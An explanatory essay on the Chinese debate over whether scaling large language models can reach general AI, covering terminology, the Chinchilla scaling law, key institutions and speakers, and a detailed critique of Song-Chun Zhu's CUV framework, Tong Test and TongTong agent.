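# Chinese scientists' and officials' views on whether large models lead to general AI

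## What "general AI" means in China, and who speaks about it

General AI means artificial intelligence that can do most of the mental work a person can, rather than only a narrow set of tasks. Much of the money now going towards it pays for large models, which are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers, trained on huge quantities of text and often images. ChatGPT, a chatbot the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on one.

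Chinese scientists disagree about whether scaling up large models will produce general AI. Some expect that it will. Others think large models are part of the answer but need something added. A few, including the head of a Beijing institute devoted solely to general AI, think they are the wrong approach, however far they are developed. The government supports work on several approaches, and translators disagree about how to translate the term its documents use for the goal.

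### One Chinese term, three English ones

The Chinese term is 通用人工智能 (tongyong rengong zhineng), in which 通用 means "general" or "for general use" and 人工智能 means "artificial intelligence". Heide notes in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* that English-language writers translate the term as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), "general artificial intelligence" or "general-purpose artificial intelligence", depending on context.

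The way 通用人工智能 is translated can change what a text commits its authors to. China's 15th Five-Year Plan, the outline of national policy for 2026 to 2030, has half a sentence on the subject: 探索通用人工智能发展路径. Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), a report by the state news agency, translates this as "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence". Johanna Costigan, a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a set of expert comments on the plan, translated the same words as "exploration of development pathways toward general-purpose AI". She took them to be about a tool's range of uses, not a humanlike mind.

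By Xinhua's wording, Beijing has told researchers to look for a route to a machine that thinks about as broadly as a person, while by Costigan's it wants software that serves many purposes, which a good chatbot arguably does already. Other readers are divided. Paul Triolo, writing in the same forum as Costigan, used "artificial general intelligence". Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* used "general artificial intelligence" and described the phrase as the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. An online post was headlined *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, and a reader replied that "general-purpose" was the better translation.

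Specialists in Chinese technology policy are also divided over the term. According to a translator's note in the English edition of *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, Yuan's (2025) interview with the AI scientist Song-Chun Zhu, Chinese writers usually use the term to mean a broadly capable AI, not one that resembles human cognition. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) reached a similar view from the term's word order in *China's Advanced AI Research*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The Chinese term puts "general" before "artificial intelligence", so the phrase "general intelligence", which suggests human minds and IQ tests, never appears. They also found a variant with the adjectives swapped, 人工通用智能, but it was far rarer and they suspected it was copied from the English.

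But Hannas and Chang later played down the difference when they spoke to the magazine The Diplomat for Kuo's *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence Myths and Misinformation*. They said "both sides are talking the same endgame," noting that Pei Wang, an AGI researcher, had proposed the Chinese term for the same concept as the English "AGI," and that Chinese documents often print "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese term.

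Neither rule fits every text. In May 2023 Beijing's city government called for the development of "large models and other general artificial intelligence technology systems", a phrase that Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) quote in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*. In this usage large models already count as general AI, so it makes no sense to ask whether they will lead to it. Zhu means something far more demanding, even in the interview whose translator chose "general-purpose". He requires a system that can take on unlimited tasks, notice for itself what needs doing, and act on values of its own. The state-run Economic Daily, which Heide cites, falls between the two, describing "an AI system with universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". Many companies have no shared definition even among their own staff, according to the Geopolitechs newsletter post *What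 is AGI*.

The meaning of each use depends on its context. The dispute over large models arises only with the more demanding sense, AI that can do most human cognitive tasks. "General AI" is the most neutral English term for that sense.

### How engineers train a large model

A large language model is a large model that works with text. It is a network of numbers, called parameters, that engineers first set at random and a training program then adjusts. Most large language models use the transformer, a design Google engineers proposed in 2017. Its distinctive feature is a mechanism that weighs how strongly each piece of a text bears on every other piece.

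Training begins with software that cuts a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model receives a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The program looks up which token actually came next and computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. If the text is "the capital of France is Paris", a model that gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5 incurs a penalty of 0.69, while a probability of 0.9 would reduce the penalty to 0.11. A procedure called backpropagation works out which small change to each parameter would have lowered the penalty, and the program makes all those changes at once. It repeats this on further stretches of text, for trillions of tokens. The average penalty on text the model has not seen before is its prediction error, or loss.

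The resulting model can continue a text but is a poor assistant. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and a reward signal strengthens the ones that people prefer or that a program verifies as correct. Much of recent models' skill at mathematics and coding comes from this later stage.

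Critics focus on the first stage. Hannas and colleagues stress in their 2025 paper that such a model's knowledge comes from statistical relations between tokens, while a person's comes from dealing with the world. Chinese researchers disagree about whether that difference matters, and this is a large part of their debate.

### What the scaling law predicts

The case for building larger models rests on a regularity in that prediction error. Researchers at the AI company DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted one formula to the results:

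L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite text, because no reader could predict every next word. A and B set how much error comes from having a finite model and finite text, and the exponents a and b set how fast those errors shrink as N and D grow. People often call this the Chinchilla law, after the model the team built using it.

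The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Putting some sizes into the formula gives:

| Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | Error from model size, A/N^a | Error from limited text, B/D^b | Loss (L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.183 | 0.163 | 2.04 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.038 | 0.163 | 1.89 |
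| 70 billion | 14 trillion | 0.083 | 0.086 | 1.86 |

Going from 7 to 70 billion parameters on the same text lowers the loss from 2.04 to 1.94, or about 5%. The part of the error that depends on model size falls by more than half, but it was already small. The smaller model's uncertainty about the next token is equivalent, on average, to choosing among 7.7 equally likely options, and the larger model's to choosing among 6.9. Another tenfold increase in parameters lowers the loss by only a little over 2%.

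The last two rows take about the same computation to train, roughly six times N times D. At these sizes, the extra text helps more than the extra parameters, which was the practical news in 2022. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, puts the best balance at about 20 tokens per parameter, compared with only one or two for earlier flagship models such as GPT-3. It adds that this ratio is best only for minimizing training loss with a fixed amount of training computation. Developers who want a model that takes little computation to run make it smaller and train it for longer.

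The formula is also less reliable than it looks. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted it to smaller training runs and used it to predict larger ones, and the predictions got worse as the gap in computation grew. The 700-billion row above is therefore an illustration, not a forecast.

Even if the formula were exact, it would describe only error on text, not reasoning, learning a new job, or knowing when one is wrong. The claim that lower loss leads to general AI also assumes that a system which predicts text well enough must have acquired the abilities that produced the text.

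Some very good scientists accept that premise. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, credits the intuition to Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and holds that models already reason by predicting the next symbol. Hannas and colleagues, who report his view, counter it with research finding that some abilities that seemed to "emerge" suddenly in larger models were artefacts of how researchers scored the tests. They also note that false statements persisted as models grew. Their review dates from January 2025 and draws mostly on GPT-4-generation models, so it is a poor guide to what later systems can do.

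The 5% figure doesn't settle the matter for either side, because loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy. A model could improve a great deal on the few tokens that carry the answer to a hard problem while the average hardly changed. Loss could also fall because the model got better at predicting easy tokens, such as commas.

### Three claims about large models

A researcher can accept every number above and still hold any of three positions on where large models lead.

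The sufficiency claim is that making current models larger is enough to reach general AI. Alibaba's research arm, the DAMO Academy, came close to making this claim in June 2021, when it announced a trillion-parameter model and said it aimed to make it the world's leading AGI model (Hannas et al., 2022). Stating that ambition is not the same as arguing that size alone is enough, and companies seldom specify in their announcements whether they think it is.

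The component claim is that general AI needs large models but also needs something more. Huang Tiejun, founder and former director of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, expects the scaling law to keep working, but he thinks general AI also needs brain-inspired designs and systems that learn by acting in an environment.

The dead-end claim is that large models do not lead to general AI, no matter how large they get. Zhu, its best-known Chinese advocate, compares the achievements of China's large models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon.

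The component claim and the dead-end claim both deny that scale is enough, but only the dead-end claim also rejects large models as a foundation. Someone who says "Adding parameters will not get us to general AI" may still think large models will supply most of it. Hannas and colleagues found much scepticism among senior Chinese scientists in 2025 about whether language models could lead to general AI "by themselves". Because of that qualification, the finding does not show that these scientists hold the dead-end claim.

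### The institutions

Two Beijing institutes with similar names differ on whether large models lead to general AI. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which holds one of the country's leading AI conferences, has been close to the large-model effort from early on. It also has a major stake in brain emulation, the attempt to reproduce the brain's workings in a computer. Zhu founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) in late 2020 on the premise that language models trained on big data are a dead end. CSET's *Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* describes it as the only Chinese lab that openly makes AGI its sole mission, with space for 1,000 staff.

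The Chinese Academy of Sciences is the state's main research organisation. Its Institute of Automation, in Beijing, works on large models and on brain-inspired AI, which copies features of biological brains in its units or learning rules.

Tsinghua University and Peking University train and employ many of the people in this debate. All these institutions are closely linked. BIGAI operates jointly with AI centres at both universities. Huang has been a vice dean at Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, where Zhu is dean, and Tsinghua's Tang Jie has been a leading figure at BAAI.

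Alibaba and Baidu are established internet companies that were training very large models before ChatGPT appeared. DeepSeek is a younger company that became famous abroad for its openly released R1 model. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said publicly that he wants to create AGI. Zhipu, which Tang founded, and MiniMax had gone public by March 2026, and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, was expected to follow, according to Triolo's contribution to DigiChina's forum.

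### What a speaker's post is worth

The most authoritative statements in China come from documents such as five-year plans and readouts from the Politburo, the Communist Party's 24-member leadership body. Individuals' statements carry less authority, and the kind of authority varies by speaker.

A minister runs a department of the State Council, the executive branch of the government, so a minister's prepared statement is government policy or close to it. For example, *China to strengthen the development of AI technologies* (Li, 2025) reports a press conference at which Yin Hejun, the minister of science and technology, said the state intends to strengthen AI through central planning from 2026 to 2030. Such a statement is good evidence of the state's intentions, but it isn't evidence of what large models can do.

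A foreign ministry spokesperson gives journalists positions that the ministry has cleared, which show what China wants other governments to hear. The spokesperson does not write AI rules or fund research, and has no special expertise in neural networks.

Zhu sits on the national committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), the national political advisory body. Its members can submit proposals to the government. Departments reply to these proposals but need not adopt them, and the CPPCC passes no laws. Zhu's seat lets him put his opinions to the government but does not make them official, although foreign reports sometimes treat them that way.

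"Academician" is the title for members of the Chinese Academy of Sciences or the Chinese Academy of Engineering, who elect new members. It is the country's highest scientific honour. Officials consult academicians, often on subjects not closely related to the work that earned them the title, but the title itself gives them no authority to make decisions.

Company founders know better than most outsiders what their models can do, but they also have investors to keep happy. In remarks published by Geopolitechs, Zhu complains that most company people who talk about AGI are entrepreneurs using the word to raise funds. He has a point, but he also has an institute to fund. According to CSET, he has compared its work, in statements to state bodies, to "two bombs, one satellite", the programme that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite. A scientist who asks the state for money on that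 scale also has a reason to say that the rival approach won't work.

Many of the speakers hold several posts at once. Tang, for example, is both a professor and a founder. Others have changed posts, such as Wu Zhaohui, who went from vice minister to vice president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The table gives one spelling for each person, with the surname first except for Song-Chun Zhu and Andrew Yao, who are better known with the surname last. Most of the posts come from a list that Hannas and colleagues published in January 2025. Zhu's come from a profile in World Robot Conference's *迈向通用人工智能* (2026), and those of Yao and Xue from Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024).

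| Name | Chinese | Also written | Post | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song-Chun Zhu | 朱松纯 | Zhu Songchun | Director of BIGAI; dean at Peking University | July 2026 |
| Tang Jie | 唐杰 | Jie Tang | Professor at Tsinghua; founder of Zhipu | January 2025 |
| Huang Tiejun | 黄铁军 | Tiejun Huang | Founder and former director of BAAI; vice dean at Peking University | January 2025 |
| Zhang Yaqin | 张亚勤 | Ya-Qin Zhang | Founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research; former president of Baidu | January 2025 |
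| Xu Bo | 徐波 | Bo Xu | Director of the Institute of Automation | January 2025 |
| Zeng Yi | 曾毅 | Yi Zeng | Head of a brain-inspired AI laboratory at the Institute of Automation | January 2025 |
| Pu Muming | 蒲慕明 | Muming Poo | Director of a brain science centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences | January 2025 |
| Shen Xiangyang | 沈向洋 | Harry Shum | Academic committee director at Peking University's AI institute; former Microsoft executive | January 2025 |
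| Zheng Qinghua | 郑庆华 | Qinghua Zheng | President of Tongji University; engineering academician | January 2025 |
| Wu Zhaohui | 吴朝晖 | Zhaohui Wu | Vice president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | March 2024 |
| Liang Wenfeng | 梁文锋 | Wenfeng Liang | Chief executive of DeepSeek | March 2026 |
| Andrew Yao | 姚期智 | Yao Qizhi | Computer scientist; Turing Award winner | January 2024 |
| Xue Lan | 薛澜 | Lan Xue | Director of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance | January 2024 |

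### Safety and security in one word

Official statements on the dangers of AI are also hard to translate, because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". A translator's note in the English edition of *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), a policy led by China's industry ministry (MIIT), defines safety as protection from accidental harm and security as protection from deliberate harm, and leaves the translator to choose between them in each sentence. The note is attached to the stock official phrase "coordinate development with security", which sounds in English like a remark about national defence, although the Chinese could equally refer to protection from a runaway AI system.

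The Sixth Tone article distinguishes AI safety from AI security differently. In it, AI safety means keeping humans in control of AI, while AI security covers hacking and "content security", the control of what a model may say. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, told the magazine that policy documents and industry papers are sometimes unclear about which of the two they are discussing.

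An official who promises more *anquan* may mean protection against loss of human control, hackers, or chatbots that discuss forbidden subjects. For example, in March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued standards in the name of AI safety. According to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), these standards write the Party's existing information controls into the rules for AI.

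## Song-Chun Zhu's argument that larger language models cannot become general AI

Soon after ChatGPT made large models famous, Song-Chun Zhu, the director of BIGAI, began arguing against them as a route to general AI. In *朱松纯：中国AI产业，不要被“马斯克信仰”带偏*, an interview for the news site Tencent Technology, Xiaojing (2026) calls him one of the firmest and most persistent critics of the belief in scale, and notes that his core judgement had not changed in three years. Unlike most critics, he also leads a programme to build an alternative.

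His argument runs as follows:

1. A general AI must be able to handle unlimited tasks, set tasks for itself and act on values of its own.
2. A language model learns statistical links between words, which give it neither goals nor an understanding of the world.
3. A system's architecture, meaning its parts and how they work together, limits what training can produce.
4. More data, parameters and computing power therefore cannot turn a language model into a general AI.

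Zhu's conclusion depends mostly on his claim about architecture. Without it, his argument shows only that today's language models fall short of his standard, which a few more years of development might fix.

### What Zhu means by general AI

Zhu set out these three requirements to Xiaojing in July 2026, much as he had to Yuan in January 2025. To set its own tasks, a system must form goals, plan, and adjust the plan as results come in. To act on values, it must know why it is doing something and what it should or should not do. In *Brain in a Vat*, Ma, Zhang and Zhu (2023) add a world model, an internal picture of how things behave that guides an agent's actions. In their LEGO example, the world model covers the bricks and how they fit together, the values make a castle the goal, and the tasks, such as finding a brick and putting it in place, follow from the two.

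Ma and colleagues use the word "unlimited" because they conclude that no finite list of tasks is enough to make a machine general. A threshold of 100 tasks, for example, would be arbitrary, because there is no reason to choose 100 over 101. They argue that if a machine that can do N tasks is not general, one more task will not make it general, and that this holds for every N.

This is the old puzzle of the heap. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to create one, yet heaps exist. The argument shows that any cut-off would be arbitrary, but not that a machine with enough varied skills would still lack general intelligence.

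Peng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *The Tong Test*, a paper Zhu co-wrote, make the idea of a task more exact. They write a task as a pair, T = (φ_initial, φ_target), where each φ is a set of states of the world:

φ = {s | f_i(s) = t_i, i = 1, 2, …, k}

Here s is a state, the functions f_i pick out features of it, such as the distance between two objects, and the t_i are the values those features must have. Filling a cup means moving from any state in which the cup is empty to any state in which it is full. The colour of the tablecloth doesn't matter unless one of the functions picks it out. Since positions and other quantities vary continuously, the number of possible tasks is infinite.

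But even a narrow machine can have infinitely many tasks. One that can only fill cups has a task for every place a cup might stand, and a chatbot accepts infinitely many requests. Zhu needs a standard based on competence across very different and unfamiliar situations, and that competence comes in degrees.

Zhu does not always define general AI the same way. On 25 October 2026, a military news site carried an article he wrote for the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. In it, he defined general AI as a system that can learn, reason and decide across fields and can match or exceed humans at any cognitive task. He mentioned values in the next sentence, as part of what the research ultimately aims to build.

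The definition Zhu gave in July rules out any system without values of its own, however much it can do. Under the definition in the People's Daily, he would have to show that some cognitive task is impossible without such values.

### Words without a world

The "Brain in a Vat" paper is the fullest statement of Zhu's case against language models. Its title comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which a brain floats in a tank while a supercomputer feeds its nerves signals so convincing that the brain believes it is eating, working and talking as usual. Putnam argued that when this brain uses the word "vat", it does not refer to a real vat, because it has never had any contact with one. Ma and colleagues think a language model is in the same position, because it has learned which words go together but nothing connects those words to real things.

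Ma and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, talk to each other, starting with the remark "It is hot today". After exchanging advice about sunscreen and ice cream, the copies repeatedly thanked each other and wished each other a nice day. The researchers take this as a sign that symbols without grounding lead only to more symbols. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to be a polite assistant, and neither copy had a task that required new information.

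The test results they collected are stronger. GPT-4 scored at about the 93rd percentile on the reading section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam. On the fill-in-the-blank mathematics questions of the gaokao, the Chinese equivalent, it scored 16% at best, while people averaged 73%. It did well in subjects where cramming helps, such as history and biology, and worse in mathematics and physics. It also did poorly on "walls", puzzles from the quiz show *Only Connect* in which players sort words into four hidden groups. It solved at most 7, while human players solved 285 of 494. Zhu's own team also found that models reasoned worse when arbitrary symbols replaced familiar words.

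These results are for models from 2023, and the mathematical ones are out of date. Mathematics was where Ma and colleagues saw the clearest sign of cramming, but within three years GPT-4's successors were proving theorems that mathematicians had left open. The gaokao scores therefore did not show a limit of the whole approach.

Zhu could fairly answer that the later models owe their mathematical ability to reinforcement learning and not to the statistics of text. But the companies he criticises do both kinds of training on the same network, so his premise would then hold only for models trained on text alone, not for the ones these companies build. In his speech of 19 July 2026, he described a language model as essentially a tool for matching statistical patterns. That description fits the first stage of training much better than the finished product.

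The comparison also has a problem, because Putnam was writing about what words refer to, not about how clever the brain is. The brain in his story thinks, plans and does arithmetic as well as anyone. If a language model were in its position, it might be unable to refer to vats but still do most of the mental work a person can.

The second half of the paper, on action, makes a better case than the first, on reference. Ma and colleagues borrow the "unity of knowing and acting" from the Chinese philosopher Wang Yangming, who held that people do not yet know something if they do not act on it. A baby learns what a cup is by drinking from it, feeling its weight and dropping it. Defining a cup by shape alone would include bowls and dustbins, and defining it by its handle would exclude many teacups.

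Ma and colleagues also describe an experiment with children by the psychologists Alison Gopnik and David Sobel. A machine lights up and makes a noise when someone puts a "blicket" on it, and the children have to find out which objects are blickets. Those who try informative combinations work it out, while those who only watch remain unsure. In a simulated version, language models did no better than an agent acting at random, even when researchers fed each result back to them. Ma and colleagues suggest that the models' online training text contained little about blickets and that the models could not make up for this by experimenting.

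That is a real test of learning from action and worth repeating on newer systems. But such learning doesn't require physical objects like cups. A language model that writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again is also acting and using the result, not just reading passively. It acts on files, and whether that is enough for general AI is an open question.

The argument also poses a problem for Zhu's own agent, TongTong. It runs in a computer simulation, which is closer to Putnam's vat than a language model's situation is. If the requirement is contact with real objects, TongTong doesn't meet it either. If the requirement is acting and seeing the consequences, TongTong meets it, but language models that use tools partly meet it too.

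### Big data and small tasks

Zhu says most AI uses "big data for small tasks" and should instead use "small data for big tasks". In the first approach, engineers collect an enormous number of examples to teach a machine one narrow skill, such as labelling photographs. In the second, an agent has little data but must handle an open-ended task, such as running a household. It relies on its knowledge of causes and its preference for particular outcomes.

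Zhu counts himself among the pioneers of the data-driven approach he now criticizes, which he worked on at Harvard, Brown and UCLA from the early 1990s, according to *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, the summary of a 2025 talk published by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. He says he has advocated the alternative since 2010, long before large language models existed.

That history may explain why the slogan fits large language models imperfectly. It describes the image classifiers of the 2010s well, since each needed its own labelled data for its task. A large language model also needs far more data than a person ever sees, but one round of training prepares it for many tasks, including translation, programming and legal questions, so "big data, many tasks" would be more accurate. Peng and colleagues grant that such models generalise across language tasks.

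The amount of data large models need is still a fair criticism. Current training methods don't reproduce a child's ability to find the blickets in a few tries. But needing a lot of data makes a method inefficient, which doesn't establish Zhu's conclusion that it cannot work at any scale.

### The CUV framework

Zhu's proposed replacement has three parts: cognitive architecture (C), abilities (U) and values (V). He treats every possible general AI as a point in a space with these three dimensions, so that researchers can compare agents by how they are organised, what they can do and what they want.

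C is the system an agent uses to take in information, organise it and make decisions. Zhu thinks it needs a stable model of the world and a way to represent causes.

U covers what the agent can do, including seeing, speaking, moving and learning. Its definition varies somewhat between sources. The ICLR description refers to "potential functions (U) representing skills", while Peng and colleagues define U as the agent's understanding of physical and social rules. In the People's Daily article, Zhu interprets U as "utility" and includes both scientific models and ethical norms. An economist would expect utility to measure what an agent wants, but V represents that in this framework.

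V is a set of functions that score states of the world by how much the agent values them. Peng and colleagues use it to represent preferences that don't depend on any particular task, such as preferring blue to red, a tidy room to a messy one, or cooperation to competition. This differs from the "value functions" in reinforcement learning, which give the reward an agent can expect from a situation if it follows a given policy.

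They use the example of a hungry monkey to show how the parts work together. Hunger, a value, gives the monkey the task of getting bananas. The monkey knows from its causal knowledge that it cannot leap two metres, so it climbs the tree instead of jumping. No one told it to fetch bananas or showed it a thousand examples of monkeys fetching them. Zhu wants a machine to act the same way.

Guangming Online's *WAIC 2026｜朱松纯：通用智能，必须先回答“何以为人”* (2026), a report on Zhu's July speech, describes CUV as the world's first framework to capture AGI mathematically. Its vocabulary is useful because it makes people ask what an agent wants as well as what it can do. But the framework does not by itself show that language models cannot lead to general AI. If every agent has a place in the CUV space, so does a language model. Its architecture is a transformer, its abilities are broad but uneven, and its values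 are the preferences it acquired in training.

### Whether values have to be built in

Zhu's case for values starts with situations in which a robot has no instructions. Peng and colleagues imagine a household robot that comes across a crying baby without having been trained to deal with one, and ask whether it would ignore the baby. They also ask whether it would throw away a hundred-dollar bill on the floor next to spilled coffee, or hand sharp scissors to a small child who asked for them. Any list of rules is finite and will miss cases like these, but a robot that valued people's safety and comfort could work out what to do.

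This is a good argument that a useful household robot needs something like values, but a weaker argument that general intelligence does. A lawyer who waits for clients to bring her cases is no less able for it. Similarly, a machine that could do any mental work on request, but never started anything on its own, would meet the definition Zhu gave in the People's Daily.

Initiative can also come from a broad instruction. If someone told a robot once to look after the household, that instruction would cover the baby, the banknote and the scissors, provided the robot understood what it involved. Zhu might reply that carrying out such a vague order means weighing one good thing against another, such as a tidy room against a sleeping baby, and that something in the machine has to do the weighing. That seems right, and whatever does the weighing could reasonably be called a value system.

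But it doesn't follow that designers have to build in a value system from the start. Peng and colleagues allow that a value system may be "explicit, implicit, or mixed", and that a machine can acquire implicit values through preference learning, which uses people's judgements about which behaviour is better. AI companies already train their chatbots in much this way, so the paper, which sets out Zhu's own test, doesn't rule out large models on this point.

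Zhu's objection must then be that such preferences aren't really the model's own. According to Guangming Online, he said in July that mainstream models have no inner motive and can never answer the question "Why should I do this?" He is wrong if he means that they can't produce an answer, since any chatbot will give one. He may instead mean that the answer reflects what the developers trained into the model, but the same is true of TongTong, whose value functions came from a team in Beijing.

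Even Peng and colleagues want systems independent of the agent, in addition to its own values, to constrain the tasks it sets itself and what it does.

### Whether architecture sets a limit in advance

In early 2024, Zhu compared trying to reach general AI by making language models larger to trying to reach the moon by climbing Everest. Each camp is nearer the moon than the last, but even the best climber would need a rocket to get there. The comparison makes his view clear but gives no reason to believe it, because the two sides disagree about whether general AI is more like the moon or the summit.

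Zhu told Xiaojing that different animals have different cognitive architectures, and that no amount of data or training will give an animal abilities beyond what its architecture allows. He also compared large language models to a student who gets a large pile of exam papers in advance but never builds any structure of knowledge, and so never becomes generally capable.

The comparison with animals doesn't clearly favour Zhu. A cat can't be taught calculus, but a human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's and follows much the same plan, so it could equally serve as an example of what scale can do. People also know the limits of a cat's mind from long experience with cats, and they had no comparable experience of very large transformers before building one.

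Computer scientists can sometimes prove such limits mathematically. Under standard assumptions, a transformer that has to answer in a single pass cannot carry out certain long computations, however it is trained. Letting it write out intermediate steps removes many of these limits. *Brain in a Vat* includes related evidence from a 2023 study of multiplication, in which models' accuracy fell almost to zero as the numbers got longer. A model can get around this apparent limit of architecture, with no change to the underlying network, by working through the multiplication step by step or passing it to a calculator.

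So architectural limits exist, and some can be known in advance. To support the dead-end claim, Zhu would need to show a limit on some ability essential to general AI that remains even when models are given written reasoning, memory and tools. The animal and exam examples don't show such a limit.

More specifically, Zhu says large models lack a stable world model, a causal mechanism, a system of goals and a structure of values. If he is right about all four, a company could respond by adding them to a large model, and the result would support the component claim, that large models are part of a general AI. His case against using a large model as one part of a general AI is much weaker than his case against treating it as the whole.

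### The Tong Test

Peng and colleagues propose the Tong Test to measure progress towards general AI as they define it. The name comes from 通, the first character of the Chinese word for "general". They reject Alan Turing's test, in which a machine passes if a human judge can't tell its conversation from a person's, because it covers only language and gives a pass-or-fail result. They also reject fixed sets of exam questions.

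The Tong Test gives an agent a body in a simulated three-dimensional world, where it encounters objects, other agents and sometimes real people wearing virtual-reality headsets. The software generates new scenes for each test so that nobody can train an agent on the answers. The test measures five abilities: vision, language, cognition and reasoning, motor skills, and learning. Each has five levels, which Peng and colleagues based partly on milestones of infant development.

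Values are one further dimension, also with five levels. These range from survival and other bodily needs, through emotional and social values, to the values of the group. The scheme draws on Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs and similar theories in psychology.

A task can involve several dimensions. Cleaning a table, for example, might need vision at level 2, motor skill at level 3, reasoning at level 3 and values at level 2. An agent's score in each dimension is the highest level of task it can complete, so each agent gets six scores.

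To test an agent's values, the examiners don't tell it what they want. They might put it in a room where a cup stands near the edge of a table. If it moves the cup away from the edge, it has shown that it values safety.

This is an imaginative test, and few others look at what a machine does when left alone, but it measures something other than intelligence. A very capable robot that waits for orders would leave the cup where it was, while a simple machine with one rule about cups would move it.

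The test also cannot show that a system meets the definition of general AI. Peng and colleagues say that no finite number of tasks can establish general intelligence. Since no one can run infinitely many tasks, they use a finite sample that represents different combinations of abilities and values. Sampling is sensible, as it is in any exam, but it means they infer general intelligence from evidence they have said cannot establish it.

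If an agent lacks one of the abilities, the platform can supply it from its own library of algorithms. A language model that cannot see or move could therefore take the test, but its score would depend partly on the platform's algorithms, which further complicates comparisons with language models.

Ben Goertzel, an American AGI researcher, told Mindplex, in *The Tong test for AGI*, that general intelligence is not precisely defined the way temperature is. He thinks standard tests are useful for work in progress if people treat them as tools to play with and not as definitive measuring devices.

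### TongTong

Zhu's team has built an agent called TongTong (通通) on the CUV framework. It appears on screen as a little girl, and Zhu describes it as the first AGI agent. BIGAI has also developed an operating system, TongOS, and a programming language, TongPL, for this kind of work.

Zhu's team made her world larger in stages. In remarks published by Geopolitechs, Zhu recalls that it began as a small room with toys on a table, which she learned to pick up, move and stack. Later she could walk around a room, then live in a three-bedroom flat with a washing machine, where she dealt with parents, grandparents and eventually a younger brother called Tian Tian. The team then added a kindergarten, and later a town. One of her tasks in the town was to find out who was responsible for a cat, which meant going back and forth between different kinds of people.

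In the People's Daily article, Zhu describes a parallel growth in her values. At first she acted only on her own values, then she came to understand other people's, and finally she formed shared ones.

Version 3.0 appeared in March 2026 at the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing. According to Xiaojing, it had better spatial, cognitive and social intelligence. The team also released TongBrain (通脑), a system that connects an agent like TongTong to physical robots.

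The team rates her by comparing her with children. In 2025, ICLR listed her at the level of a three- to four-year-old on the Tong Test. By July 2026 her rating had risen to that of a five- to six-year-old, but according to Xiaojing, this applies to some of her cognitive and behavioural abilities and is based on the team's own way of measuring. In October, Zhu said that after three versions in nearly two years, she had the mental level of a preschool child.

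A five-year-old can do a huge range of things that nobody has prepared her for, such as following a joke, telling a lie or making up a game with a cardboard box. General AI is supposed to have that kind of range, but a rating that covers "some" abilities means only that TongTong matches such a child on the tasks the team chose to compare. TongTong might not match a child on the next hundred tasks.

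Guangming Online makes a bigger claim, that TongTong ranked first in the world overall in an "authoritative" evaluation and beat GPT-5 and other leading foreign models on six specific tasks. The report doesn't name the evaluation or the tasks. GPT-5 was also no longer the leading model by July 2026, when Zhu discussed Anthropic's newer Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in a speech. If the evaluation was the Tong Test or something like it, the same people defined general AI, designed the test and entered a system in it.

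Tests in simulated homes lend some support to Zhu's criticism of other systems. *TongSIM* (2025) introduces an open-source platform with 115 indoor scenes and a large simulated city, along with tests of navigation, cooperation, household work and behaviour around people. Agents that used reinforcement learning or large multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, did well on particular tasks but were poor at long-range planning, complex spatial reasoning and keeping to social norms. These results show a weakness in the systems of 2025, but they don't establish whether it is permanent or whether an agent built on CUV would overcome it.

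### The Shanghai speech

On 19 July 2026 Zhu spoke for an hour at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's biggest AI industry showcase. He had hardly appeared there in years. Xiaojing treats his absence as a kind of statement, because large models had dominated the conference, and quotes him as saying that people might listen more now that the bubble was showing signs of bursting.

In the published text of the speech, Zhu describes the AI boom as a "trio" played by Silicon Valley, Wall Street and Washington. In his account, the promise of AGI serves all three, because American companies need funding, investors need a story about growth, and the government needs technology to stay ahead of China. Zhu says this promise has drawn trillions of dollars into American data centres, power supply and chip production, and that Washington tolerates the bubble because these will stay in the country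 after it bursts.

Zhu lists three mistakes that help promote the story about large models. The first is equating large models with AGI. The second is believing that general AI will emerge if companies keep increasing data, parameters and computing power, which he calls the "scaling law". He is criticizing the conclusion that others draw from the measured scaling law, not the law itself. The third is exaggerating the danger of human extinction, which he regards as largely a marketing device.

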